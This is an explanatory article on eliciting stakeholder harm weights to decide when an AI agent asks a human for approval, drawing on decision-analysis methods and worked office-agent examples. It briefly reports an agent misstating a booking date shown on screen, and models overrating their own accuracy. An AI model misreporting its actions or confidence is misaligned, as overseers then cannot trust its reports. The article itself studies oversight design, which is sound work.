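# Eliciting harm weights from stakeholders to set when an AI agent asks for approval

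## Why an approval rule needs harm weights

Harm weights are numbers that put different kinds of damage on one scale, so that a single calculation can include both a leaked customer list and a lost sum of money. Since the 1970s, decision analysts have used structured questions to elicit such weights from people for decisions such as those about land use and research budgets. An organisation that uses an AI agent and is accountable for its use (the deployer) can use these weights to decide whether the agent should take an action or ask a person for permission first, a choice that comes up many times a day.

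An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems instead of only producing text. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle for agents that operate a computer. The agent takes a screenshot, the model works out the next step from the screenshot and the user's instructions, and the agent clicks or types. A long task often takes 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. Other agents write software, running commands and changing files.

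An approval request is a pause in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse its next action. Before August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

When an agent asks for approval every time, people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran this study in support of its own automated replacement for the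 prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so working developers may do better. Software developer Simon Willison noted how much the automated check still misses, but he agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". Constant checking also uses up the time the agent was meant to save. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues would rather have done the task than check every step.

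Never asking for approval fails too. Anthropic calls switching off all prompts unsafe in most situations, and Willison gives the examples of an agent deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database. Smaller errors can also spread, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues watched an agent report that it had chosen 4 July for a trip when the screen showed 9 July, and every later booking depends on a date like that. Seven of their first eight participants disliked checking only at the end. A user can at least redo a booking, but can't recall a confidential email. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how too many prompts produce reflexive approval, while too few allow irreversible damage.

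### The approval rule

A deployer who wants something between the two extremes can have the agent ask when

p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that a review stops, H is the harm a wrong action does, and c is the time the review takes. Both H and c are measured in reviewer minutes. One reviewer minute is a minute of work by the person who checks the agent's action.

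The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × H. If it asks, the reviewer spends c minutes for certain, and wrong actions the reviewer misses still cause harm, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × H. Asking is better when the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to the rule.

Take an action with a 1% chance of being wrong, a review that stops 80% of wrong actions, a harm of 600 minutes and a review that costs 3 minutes. Without a review the action costs 0.01 × 600 = 6 minutes on average. With one it costs 3 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 600 = 4.2 minutes. Put the other way, the review saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 minutes of harm for 3 minutes of work, so the agent asks. (A fuller account would add the cost of refusing actions that were fine, and the toll that each request takes on attention to the next.)

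DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule. Their agent should hand a decision to a human when the chance of a wrong answer, times the loss from a wrong answer, exceeds the cost of the human's labour. They assume the human is always right, which amounts to setting d at 100%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. It considers a junior language-model agent that can pass its work to a senior one. At the last step of a task, the junior agent should escalate if the gain in reliability, times the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of escalating. A review that stops a share d of errors raises reliability by p × d, so this condition is the same as the approval rule.

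A deployer can estimate three of the four numbers from the system in use. Logs show how often actions of a given kind go wrong. Planting dangerous commands among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did, gives an estimate of d. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying the time reviewers took by their hourly rate. These measurements can change whether the agent should ask. With d at 13.6% instead of 80%, the review in the worked case saves only about 0.8 minutes, so the agent should not ask unless the harm exceeds roughly 2,200 minutes.

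Testing the agent can't settle whether the harm weight should be 600 minutes or 300, yet the choice changes what the agent does. In the worked case, asking for approval is worthwhile only if the weight is above 375 minutes. If a deployer sets it at 300, asking would save 2.4 minutes but take 3, so the agent proceeds without approval. A million trial runs would show how often the agent sends a client list to the wrong address and how many names are on it, but not how much of a reviewer's time it is worth using to prevent that.

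Zhou and colleagues need no harm weights because their method counts only time. It schedules checks to minimise the time spent confirming steps, finding errors and redoing work. In a trial with 48 participants, it cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju include a separate penalty for errors, but they chose the figures themselves. For example, they told a model that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating.

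If a deployer doesn't specify how bad an error is relative to an escalation, the agent's decisions still imply a ratio. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, but not how bad an error or an escalation would be. GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to going ahead at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. By the paper's formula, those switching points are optimal if an error is about 2 times as bad as an escalation for GPT-5-mini and about 11 times as bad for GPT-5-nano, ratios that no deployer chose.

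### Adding up unlike harms

One mistake often does several kinds of harm. An agent that sends the wrong spreadsheet to a customer exposes other people's records and may also cost the company a refund. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act without a prompt, recommends that designers either combine these harms using weights fixed in advance or report each in its own unit. Separate reporting works for an evaluation, but an agent about to act has to either stop for approval or proceed. Unless the deployer sets a hard limit on each harm, the approval rule needs to combine them into a single number.

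The usual way to get one is the additive model. Each kind of consequence is an attribute with its own scale, such as the number of personal records exposed, and its range is the distance between the best and worst levels under consideration. A value function, v, turns a level x of the attribute into a score from 0 to 1. A harm weight, w, fixes how much the full range of that harm counts against the full ranges of the others. The total is the sum of the weighted scores:

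H = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the same formula for choosing between products, where a high score marks a good option. For an approval rule the scores run the other way: 0 means no harm and 1 means the worst level in the range. If the weights are in reviewer minutes, so is H. The spreadsheet case might look like this, with invented figures and value functions that are straight lines:

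| Attribute | Range | Harm weight (reviewer minutes) | Level if the action is wrong | Score | Harm (reviewer minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed | 0 to 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 400 |
| Money lost | $0 to $5,000 | 2,000 | $500 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Total, H | | | | | 600 |

The weights are one possible source of the 600. They make one record worth 4 minutes and one dollar worth 0.4 minutes, so exposing a record is as bad as losing $10. Someone has to judge what that rate should be. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, likens scores on different attributes to sums in different currencies, with the weights setting the exchange rates. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate a value trade-off, meaning how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another.

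A weight therefore depends on its range. Suppose the deployer resets the money range to run from $0 to $50,000, but nobody's views change. The money weight must then rise to 20,000 minutes. A $500 loss now scores 0.01 and still contributes 200 minutes, so H is still 600. But someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that privacy counts twice as much as money in the first version, and that money counts five times as much as privacy in the second.

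"Privacy matters more than money" has no meaning until someone specifies how much of each is at stake. A person can consistently accept the exposure of one email address to save $5,000 and refuse to expose 1,000 medical files to save $5. Morton makes the same objection to asking whether saving money or saving lives is more important. People will answer that question even though it is ill-formed. It does make sense to ask how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average.

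The British government's guide for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns against deriving weights from importance alone. In its example, safety matters to a family buying a car, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety barely helps them choose and should get a low weight. Monat calls a weight based on general importance an importance weight, and one tied to a range a swing weight. The additive model set out above needs swing weights. Analysts obtain them either by asking about moves across whole ranges (swing weighting) or by finding pairs of outcomes that a person considers equally bad (the trade-off method).

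Adding harms together also assumes that how bad one harm is does not depend on the level of another. Morton gives a counterexample of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but, given one, cares much less about the other. With AI agents, exposing customer records may be far worse if the same mistake also deletes the log that would show whose records they were. Separate weights for the two harms cannot express this, so the analyst has to merge them into one attribute or use a different formula.

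Multiplying H by p also assumes that a 1% chance of losing 600 minutes is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 6 minutes. Morton distinguishes value theory, which is based on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, from utility theory, which is based on choices between gambles. He holds that uncertain events call for utility theory, but adds that many people find questions about gambles confusing. The approval rule deals with uncertain events, so weights from the simpler questions about outcomes suit it only if the deployer is risk-neutral. A deployer who dreads a single disaster more than many small losses with the same total should give the disaster a higher H.

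### How likely and how bad

"How worried are you about a data leak?" is a poor question for setting weights, because the answer mixes how likely a leak is with how bad it would be. The approval rule takes likelihood and severity as separate inputs, and different people should supply them.

The likelihood and reach of a harm are questions of fact for people who know the system. A security engineer who has read the agent's logs can judge p better than a customer can, and events can prove the engineer wrong. According to Morton, half the events to which a well-calibrated assessor gives a 50% chance will happen. The same check works on the agent's own estimates, and they do badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overrated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

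There is no comparable test for how bad a harm is. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, argued that probabilities should come from data and expertise wherever both exist, while people are entitled to disagree about values and to have public decisions take their disagreement into account. He also noted that part of an evaluation is factual. In the spreadsheet case, the number of records in the file can be looked up, and only how bad it would be to expose them is a matter of values. Morton suggests a similar division of labour for choosing research projects, in which scientists score the projects and stakeholder representatives set the weights. By stakeholders he means everyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it, which for an agent includes outsiders its mistakes could harm.

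Confusing how likely a harm is with how bad it would be distorts the rule. A manager who gives leaks a low weight because "that would never happen here" has counted the low probability twice, once in p and again in H, and the agent will ask too seldom. An engineer who has just spent a week cleaning up after a leak may set the weight too high. It helps to ask about the harm as if it has already happened, for example, "Suppose 1,000 records have leaked. How bad is that compared with having lost $5,000?"

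### Where the methods come from

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard early reference for weighing several objectives at once. Ward Edwards wanted a method that busy officials would tolerate, and his 1976 report sets out a ten-step procedure based on simple ratings. He argued that questions about hypothetical indifference are unreliable and bore people into giving whatever answer the sequence of questions suggests. He illustrated the procedure with coastal land use in California, a federal agency's research programme and an index of water quality, but only the research programme involved real decisions.

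Detlof von Winterfeldt and Edwards followed with a textbook in 1986, which Morton calls seminal. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) lists it among the books that treat strength of preference with care, and describes that subject as an active research area in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1994, Edwards and Barron offered improved versions of the simple rating approach in *SMARTS and SMARTER*.

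All of this work concerned choices people make themselves, usually one at a time. No published study appears to have used these methods to obtain harm weights for an agent's approval requests. The evidence on how well people answer the questions comes from other fields, mainly decision analysis and public health.

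## Choosing the harms and the scales to measure them

Someone has to list the harms before anyone can weight them, and people's first lists tend to be too short. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three studies in which participants wrote down their objectives for an important decision. The participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. Leaving a harm off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the agent will never ask for approval because of it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, cite a simulation in which omissions did more damage as the number of objectives and the number of missing ones grew.

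Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names or when someone warned them that objectives were missing. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also suggest asking about extreme or unusual scenarios. They note that group members come up with better and more varied ideas when they first work alone than when they brainstorm together.

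A longer list of harms makes double counting more likely. Suppose a deployer lists both "records exposed" and "money lost", and a leak would bring a fine. Someone who thinks of the fine while weighting the records will count it twice. The fine belongs under money, and the weight on records should cover only harm to the people named in them. Published taxonomies of AI harm don't prevent this, because they are designed to sort incidents, not to add up damage. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a taxonomy with separate categories for "emotional & psychological" harm and "psychological" harm.

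The list also has to be short enough for people to weight carefully. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) used ten attributes to model the preferences of members of a consulting firm. Ten attributes form 45 pairs that might interact, compared with only 10 pairs for five attributes. A deployer can drop a harm that is too small to affect the agent's choice. For example, if an action has a 1% chance of being wrong and a review stops 80% of errors, a harm worth 100 reviewer minutes at its worst justifies only 0.8 minutes of review. Several harms of that size can still matter together, so merging them is safer than deleting them all.

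### Natural, constructed and proxy scales

Each harm on the list needs a scale. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* says that a good attribute is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The number of personal records sent to the wrong person does well on most of these. It is unambiguous once the deployer defines a record, and comprehensive if the scale reaches the largest leak the agent could cause. It is operational because the agent can count the records before it acts, and understandable because a customer can picture a leak of 50 records. But it is not fully direct, because people fear what a stranger might do with the records, which the count doesn't measure.

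A natural scale uses a familiar unit, such as dollars or hours. Where no such unit exists, an analyst can write a constructed scale, which describes each level in words. For damage to reputation, level 0 might be "nobody outside notices", level 1 "a client complains" and level 2 "a client leaves". A proxy scale measures something linked to the harm instead of the harm itself. For example, the number of files an agent deletes is a proxy for the hours that colleagues will spend redoing work.

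People tend to give proxies too much weight. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) tested this in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* with choices about pollution control. Each participant traded the cost of control against the amount of illness that pollution causes and, separately, against the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Under expected utility theory, the weight on emissions should follow from the judgments about illness and the link between emissions and illness. Nearly all participants gave emissions more weight than that. When the researchers applied the judgments to a simulated policy decision, the excess weight caused a substantial loss.

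The researchers compared three explanations. People might treat an emissions level as if it would cause the most likely amount of illness, or as if it would cause the worst. They might also ignore the link between emissions and illness and answer from a general sense of how important health is compared with money. The results strongly favoured the last explanation.

The same mistake could easily happen with deleted files. Suppose that deleting 1,000 files causes 2 hours of rework on average, and that a manager would spend 500 reviewer minutes to prevent 10 hours of rework. If harm is proportional to hours of rework, preventing the loss of 1,000 files is worth 100 minutes. A manager who hears only "1,000 files" may think that losing work is serious and say 500 again, which is five times too many. The agent would then ask for approval of deletions too often. Nobody appears to have tested this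 with agents, and the pollution experiment covered only one proxy, so the size of the error could be quite different.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding proxies or, failing that, building a model that links the proxy to the real objective and weighting only the objective. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a similar approach for people who receive a ready-made list of attributes. An agent often needs such a model, because it can count files before deleting them but can't observe the rework that the deletion would cause. An engineer can estimate the hours of rework per file from past accidents, and stakeholders can then weight the hours.

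### An office agent with five attributes

Consider an invented agent that handles email, shared files and small payments for an office. It has five attributes:

| Attribute | Range | Remaining problem with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | $0 to $2,000 | None of note |
| Personal records sent to the wrong person | 0 to 200 records | Partly a proxy for harm to the people named |
| Work destroyed | 0 to 10 hours of rework | The agent has to estimate it from the files |
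| Outsiders misled by a wrong message | 0 to 50 people | Partly a proxy for what they do as a result |
| Reviewer time | 0 to 600 minutes | None of note |

Each range runs from no harm to the worst harm that one action could plausibly cause. If the agent's payment card has a $2,000 limit, its largest client file covers 200 people, and its longest mailing list has 50 addresses, then the ranges end at $2,000, 200 people's records, and 50 recipients. If the agent later gains access to a file on 5,000 people, the records range and its weight no longer fit, so the deployer should have the agent ask for approval every time until someone has reset both.

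On a linear scale, the full range of reviewer time is worth 600 reviewer minutes by definition, and people judge the other four attributes against it. Review time already enters the approval rule as c, so H adds up only the other four harms. If the reviewer also repairs the agent's mistakes, those hours count only as work destroyed.

Two of the scales need tighter definitions before anyone weights them. One counts records, so a list of 200 work email addresses scores the same as a list of 200 salaries. The deployer could restrict this attribute to contact details and give salaries their own. It could also count one salary as, say, ten contact details, but that number is a value judgment and should come from the people who set the weights. The other scale counts people who read wrong information, but 50 people who read the wrong date for an office party suffer less than 50 who read the wrong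 bank details.

### When harms can be added

Besides good scales, the additive model needs preferences that meet the conditions set out in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the rate at which a person trades one for the other does not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose the office manager considers losing $500 as bad as exposing 50 records when the agent has misled nobody. Preferential independence requires that she also consider them equally bad when it has misled 50 people. If this holds for every pair among three or more attributes, then under some technical conditions an additive formula can reproduce her ranking of outcomes that are certain.

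For uncertain outcomes, there is a stricter condition called additive independence. It requires that a person's preferences among gambles depend only on the chances for each attribute taken separately. A pair of gambles tests this:

- In the first gamble, there is a 50% chance that the agent exposes 200 records and misleads 50 people, and a 50% chance that it does neither.
- In the second, there is a 50% chance that it only exposes 200 records, and a 50% chance that it only misleads 50 people.

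Each harm has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the manager must be indifferent between them if additive independence holds. If she prefers the second because she dreads both harms happening together, adding the two harms understates how bad the combination is.

She may have good reason to. Suppose the agent sends a stranger the records of 50 clients, then emails the same clients to tell them that their data is safe. They won't change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, so the leak does more harm than it would have without the message. The false message also changes how many dollars the manager would give up to prevent the leak, so preferential independence fails as well.

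Keeney and Raiffa's usual alternative is the multiplicative form:

1 + Kh = (1 + Kk₁v₁)(1 + Kk₂v₂) … (1 + Kkₙvₙ)

Here h is the total harm, on a scale where every attribute at its worst gives 1. Each v is the score of one attribute, and each k is the harm when that attribute alone is at its worst. The constant K describes how the harms interact, and setting every score to 1 gives the equation for K. If the k values add up to 1, K is zero and the harms simply add. If the sum is less than 1, K is positive and the harms make each other worse. If the sum is more than 1, K is negative and the harms partly overlap. The form requires only that a person's preferences among gambles on some attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others.

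With two attributes the formula becomes:

h = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + Kk₁k₂v₁v₂

Suppose the manager puts exposing 200 records at 2,000 reviewer minutes, misleading 50 people at 1,000, and both together at 4,000. Dividing the first two figures by 4,000 gives k values of 0.5 and 0.25, which make K equal to 2. The leak of 50 records scores 0.25 and the false message to 50 people scores 1. The additive form gives 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 minutes. The multiplicative form adds 250, for a total of 1,750.

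The choice between the additive and multiplicative models rarely changes what the agent does. With a 3-minute review that stops 80% of errors, the agent should ask for approval when the chance of error is above 0.25% under the additive model and above about 0.21% under the multiplicative one, so the choice matters only for actions with a chance of error between those figures.

The multiplicative form uses a single K for every interaction, so if it covered all four harms, misleading clients would also make a lost dollar worse, which the manager may not believe. She can avoid this by using the formula only for records and misled people, then adding money and rework as before. But the formula still adds the extra 250 minutes when none of the misled people had their records exposed, because the two counts don't show whether the groups overlap. It may be better to give people who are both exposed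 and misled their own attribute and leave them out of the other two counts, so that simple addition works again.

Real preferences may fit neither the additive nor the multiplicative model. *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making*, by Fischer, Kamlet and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which managers avoided risk when several attributes involved gains but sought it when they involved losses. Neither model allows for that switch. All of the office agent's harms are losses, so an analyst can at least describe every outcome as a loss from the same starting point. But a deployer may not want its agent to seek risk when facing losses, as those managers did, which is one reason to follow Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's advice to ask about the value of outcomes separately from attitudes to risk.

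### Severity ladders

A severity ladder looks like a way to avoid most of this work. It describes several levels of severity for each kind of harm, and harms on the same level count as roughly equal. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a ladder with five levels and ten kinds of harm. Theirs was a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The 272 experts spread 100 percentage points across the five levels for each AI risk they knew about. Three of the ten kinds of harm look like this:

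| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to society-wide loss of privacy |
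| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Matching the ends of the ladder's bands gives its implied exchange rates. At the "substantial" level, 99 casualties match $100 million, or about $1 million a casualty. One million deaths match $10 billion at the top of "severe" ($10,000 a death) but $100 billion at the bottom of "catastrophic" ($100,000 a death). The rate for privacy falls from $1,000 a person at the top of "minor" to $100 at the top of "substantial".

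If harms on the same level need not be exactly equal, the ladder barely limits the exchange rate between casualties and dollars. Within "substantial", one casualty could match $100 million, or 99 casualties could match $1 million, so the implied value of preventing a casualty could be anywhere from about $10,000 to $100 million.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors at each level might not be equivalent. They class "authoritarian lock-in" with more than 1 million deaths, but suggest it might be closer to more than 100 million. They originally set the lowest catastrophic loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because people who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level and multiplied the implied dollar value of a death at that threshold by ten, although nobody had been discussing the value of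 a life. The researchers say that fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study.

These problems would matter more for an approval rule than they do for the study's purpose, which was to compare broad risks to society. The levels are also far too coarse for the office agent. Every loss in its money range is "negligible", so losing $5 and losing $2,000 get the same level. A deployer also can't add up the level numbers, because two "minor" harms at level 2 would equal one "severe" harm at level 4, even though two minor losses total at most $2 million and a severe one starts at $100 million.

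A deployer could write a finer ladder that puts, say, a $500 loss and a leak of 50 records on the same level. That would equate each leaked record with a $10 loss. Stakeholders make the same kind of judgment themselves in swing weighting or the trade-off method, but here whoever writes the ladder makes it for them.

### Rankings without numbers

Vei and colleagues avoid exchange rates between harms by asking only for a ranking. They argue that people can agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. Their method ranks groups of people by how serious it is when AI harms them. In their illustration, artists and content creators rank lowest of nine groups and the general public highest. They then score each category of harm by how often its incidents affected each group. Using 816 annotations of real incidents, political and economic harms scored highest,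 at 0.85 out of 1, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

Small changes to the order of the groups hardly mattered. After up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups, the rankings of harm categories still had correlations of at least 0.97. Larger changes could move the score for physical harm anywhere between 0.13 and 0.86. The method also depends on numbers more than it appears to, because its formula spaces the nine groups equally. The score is therefore a rescaled average rank, and moving from first to second counts as much as moving from eighth to ninth.

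A ranking of harms can't set an approval threshold, though it can help a regulator decide which harms to examine first. Suppose the office manager ranks the full ranges from worst to least bad as records, work, money and reviewer time. Weights of 900, 800, 700 and 600 minutes fit that order, but so do 9,000, 800, 700 and 600. If the agent's next email would expose 50 records when sent to the wrong address, a quarter of the range, the harm is 225 minutes under the first set of weights and 2,250 under the second. With the same chance of error and the same review as in the first worked case, the threshold is 375 minutes, so the agent sends the email under the first set and asks for approval under the second.

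The ranking does settle some cases. The manager ranks a leak of all 200 records as worse than 600 minutes of reviewer time, so the agent should ask before risking a leak that size. For 50 records, the ranking implies only that the harm is worse than 150 minutes of reviewer time, which isn't enough to decide whether to ask. For that, the deployer needs to know how many times worse one harm is than another.

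## Swing weighting, step by step

Swing weighting measures how many times worse one harm is than another by asking a person about one change at a time. The person imagines an outcome in which every harm is at the worst level in its range, then says how much fixing each harm would help. Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, credit the method to von Winterfeldt and Edwards's 1986 textbook and call it simple and popular.

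### Questioning the office manager

For the office agent, the analyst asking the questions starts by describing the worst outcome, which scores 0. The agent has sent 200 people's records to the wrong person, lost $2,000, misled 50 outsiders and destroyed 10 hours of work, and a reviewer has spent 600 minutes on checks. One mistake would rarely cause all of this, but describing it gives every harm the same starting point.

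The analyst then asks, "If you could undo just one of these completely, which would it be?" The manager picks the leak, so the swing from 200 exposed records to none gets 100 points. The analyst keeps asking what she would undo next until all five are in order. She chooses the money, then the misled outsiders, but can't decide between the rework and the reviewer's time.

Next she rates each swing against the leak by answering questions such as "If undoing the leak is worth 100, how much is it worth to get the $2,000 back?" She says 50, so recovering the money would be half as much of an improvement as undoing the leak. She rates the harm of misleading outsiders at 40, and rework and reviewer time at 25 each.

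The analyst checks the ratios as they appear. Points of 100 and 25 mean that undoing the leak is worth four times as much as giving the reviewer back 10 hours. Edwards recommended checking the implied ratios after every judgment and expected people to revise their earlier answers. The analyst can also test sums. Money, rework and reviewer time add up to 100 points, so undoing all three should seem exactly as good as undoing the leak. Money and misled outsiders add up to 90, so undoing both should seem slightly less good. If the manager would much rather undo both than undo the leak, either her points are wrong or the harms don't simply add.

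A question about a gamble can also check the scores. Troffaes and Sahlin note that analysts don't usually interpret swing scores as preferences between gambles, and they show how to do so. A score of 50 for money means that getting the $2,000 back for certain is as good as a 50% chance of undoing the leak and a 50% chance of undoing nothing. If the manager would give up the certain $2,000 only for at least a 70% chance of undoing the leak, money should score 70. Gambles confuse many people, so this question is safer as a check on the simpler one than as a replacement.

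The last step is to normalise the points by dividing each by their sum, which is 240:

| Attribute | Swing | Points | Normalised weight | Harm weight (reviewer minutes) | Reviewer minutes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed | 200 records to 0 | 100 | 0.417 | 2,400 | 12 per record |
| Money lost | $2,000 to $0 | 50 | 0.208 | 1,200 | 0.6 per dollar |
| Outsiders misled | 50 people to 0 | 40 | 0.167 | 960 | 19.2 per person |
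| Work destroyed | 10 hours to 0 | 25 | 0.104 | 600 | 60 per hour of rework |
| Reviewer time | 600 minutes to 0 | 25 | 0.104 | 600 | 1 per minute |

### From points to reviewer minutes

The last two columns come from the reviewer-time row. Its full range is 600 minutes and the manager gave it 25 points, so one point is worth 24 minutes. Multiplying each attribute's points by 24 gives its harm weight. If the value functions are linear, dividing an attribute's harm weight by its range gives the rate for one record, dollar, person or hour.

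With these rates, the agent can add up the different kinds of harm a single mistake would do. Suppose an email sent to the wrong address would expose 20 records, mislead 5 people and cost a $100 refund. The total harm is 240 + 96 + 60 = 396 reviewer minutes. This is above the 375-minute threshold from the first worked case, so the agent asks for approval, even though none of the three harms would reach the threshold alone.

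The approval rule compares harms with reviewer time, so reviewer time has to be one of the swings. Without it, the other four can only be compared with each other. The manager's answers would still show that the leak is twice as bad as losing $2,000, but not whether preventing either is worth a minute of someone's time or a week. A deployer could instead convert dollars to minutes at the reviewer's hourly wage, but that assumes the wage is the right value for the reviewer's time without asking anyone.

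There is an exception when review time is fixed. For decisions under a fixed budget, Edwards left cost out of the weighting, divided each option's benefit by its cost, and chose the options with the highest ratios until the money ran out. A deployer with 120 reviewer minutes a day could similarly rank the day's actions by the harm that review would prevent per minute. But this requires seeing all the actions together. An agent deciding about an email at 9 a.m. doesn't know which actions will come up that afternoon, so it still needs an exchange rate between harm and review time.

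### When an implied rate looks wrong

Few people can tell whether 0.208 is the right weight for money, but a manager can judge the trade-offs it implies. At 0.6 minutes per dollar, an hour of review is worth $100. An hour of rework counts the same as an hour of review. Exposing one record is as bad as losing $20, and misleading one person is as bad as losing $32 or exposing 1.6 records. The analyst should read these rates back to the manager before the agent uses any of them.

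Suppose she objects that her reviewers cost $50 an hour, not $100. An hour of checking also delays the reviewer's other work, which may be worth more than the wage, so the lower wage doesn't prove her points wrong. If she still thinks $50 is right, 600 minutes of review should equal $500, a quarter of the money range, so reviewer time should have a quarter of money's points.

She could fix this by cutting reviewer time from 25 points to 12.5. Each point would then equal 48 minutes of review, and every other harm, measured in review time, would double. Exposing a record would be as bad as 24 minutes of review, and an hour of rework would be as bad as two hours of review. Or she could raise money from 50 points to 100. Among the harms measured in review time, only money would change, to 1.2 minutes per dollar. But losing $2,000 would then be as bad as exposing 200 records, so exposing one record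 would be as bad as losing $10 instead of $20.

Both changes give the $50 she wanted, but the agent would behave differently under each. For an email that could expose 20 records and do no other harm, the total is 480 minutes if she cuts reviewer time and 240 if she raises money. With the threshold at 375, the agent asks for approval in the first case and sends the email in the second. The analyst should therefore show her both full sets of rates and ask which one she would defend, rather than correct the points for her.

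Sometimes the value function is wrong even though the points are fine. The manager may accept 2,400 minutes for 200 records but think 12 minutes is far too little for the first one, because any leak means writing to clients to admit it. She might say that exposing 20 records is a quarter as bad as exposing 200. The weight on records then stays the same, but the score for 20 records rises from 0.1 to 0.25, which raises the harm from 240 minutes to 600.

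Edwards defended straight-line functions by reporting that totals based on them typically have correlations above 0.99 with totals based on curved functions, provided that more of an attribute is always better or always worse. This is good evidence for using straight lines to rank options that differ in many ways, but weaker evidence for using them in an approval rule, where the decision can depend on a small amount of a single harm.

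### Ratings, ranks and bounds

Edwards called his 1976 procedure the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, or SMART. It starts with the least important attribute, which gets 10 points, and works upwards. An attribute with 80 points is four times as important as one with 20. If the office manager's judgments stayed the same, she would give 10 points each to rework and reviewer time, 16 to misled outsiders, 20 to money and 40 to records. Dividing each score by the total of 96 gives the same normalised weights as before. Edwards thought eight attributes were plenty and 15 too many, because on a long list the minor ones end up with trivial weights.

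The question people answer matters more than the starting point. In SMART, people rate how important each attribute is, so the weights may not reflect the ranges. Edwards knew that the weights had to fit the scales, and warned that people usually need careful instruction to understand this. In SMARTS, one of two later versions by Edwards and Barron, the questions are about swings, so they include the range. In an experiment Monat cites, swing weights followed a change of range much better than importance ratings did, though still not fully.

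SMARTER, the other version, asks only for the order of the swings and calculates the weights from it. With n attributes, the one in place k gets

wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

These are called rank-order centroid weights. Llamazares, writing about voting systems, describes them as the centroid, or centre, of a simplex, which here is the set of all weights that fit the ranking. The corners of the simplex are the extreme cases: all the weight on the top attribute, half each on the top two, a third each on the top three, and so on. The formula averages those corners.

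For five attributes it gives 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040. The office manager couldn't separate the last two, rework and reviewer time, so each gets their average, 0.065. The weight on records, 0.457, is close to the 0.417 from her points. But exposing a record now counts as much as 21 reviewer minutes instead of 12, because harms are measured in reviewer minutes and the weight on reviewer time has fallen from 0.104 to 0.065. If she had broken the tie, exposing a record would equal 15 minutes with reviewer time in fourth place and 34, more than twice as many, with it in last place.

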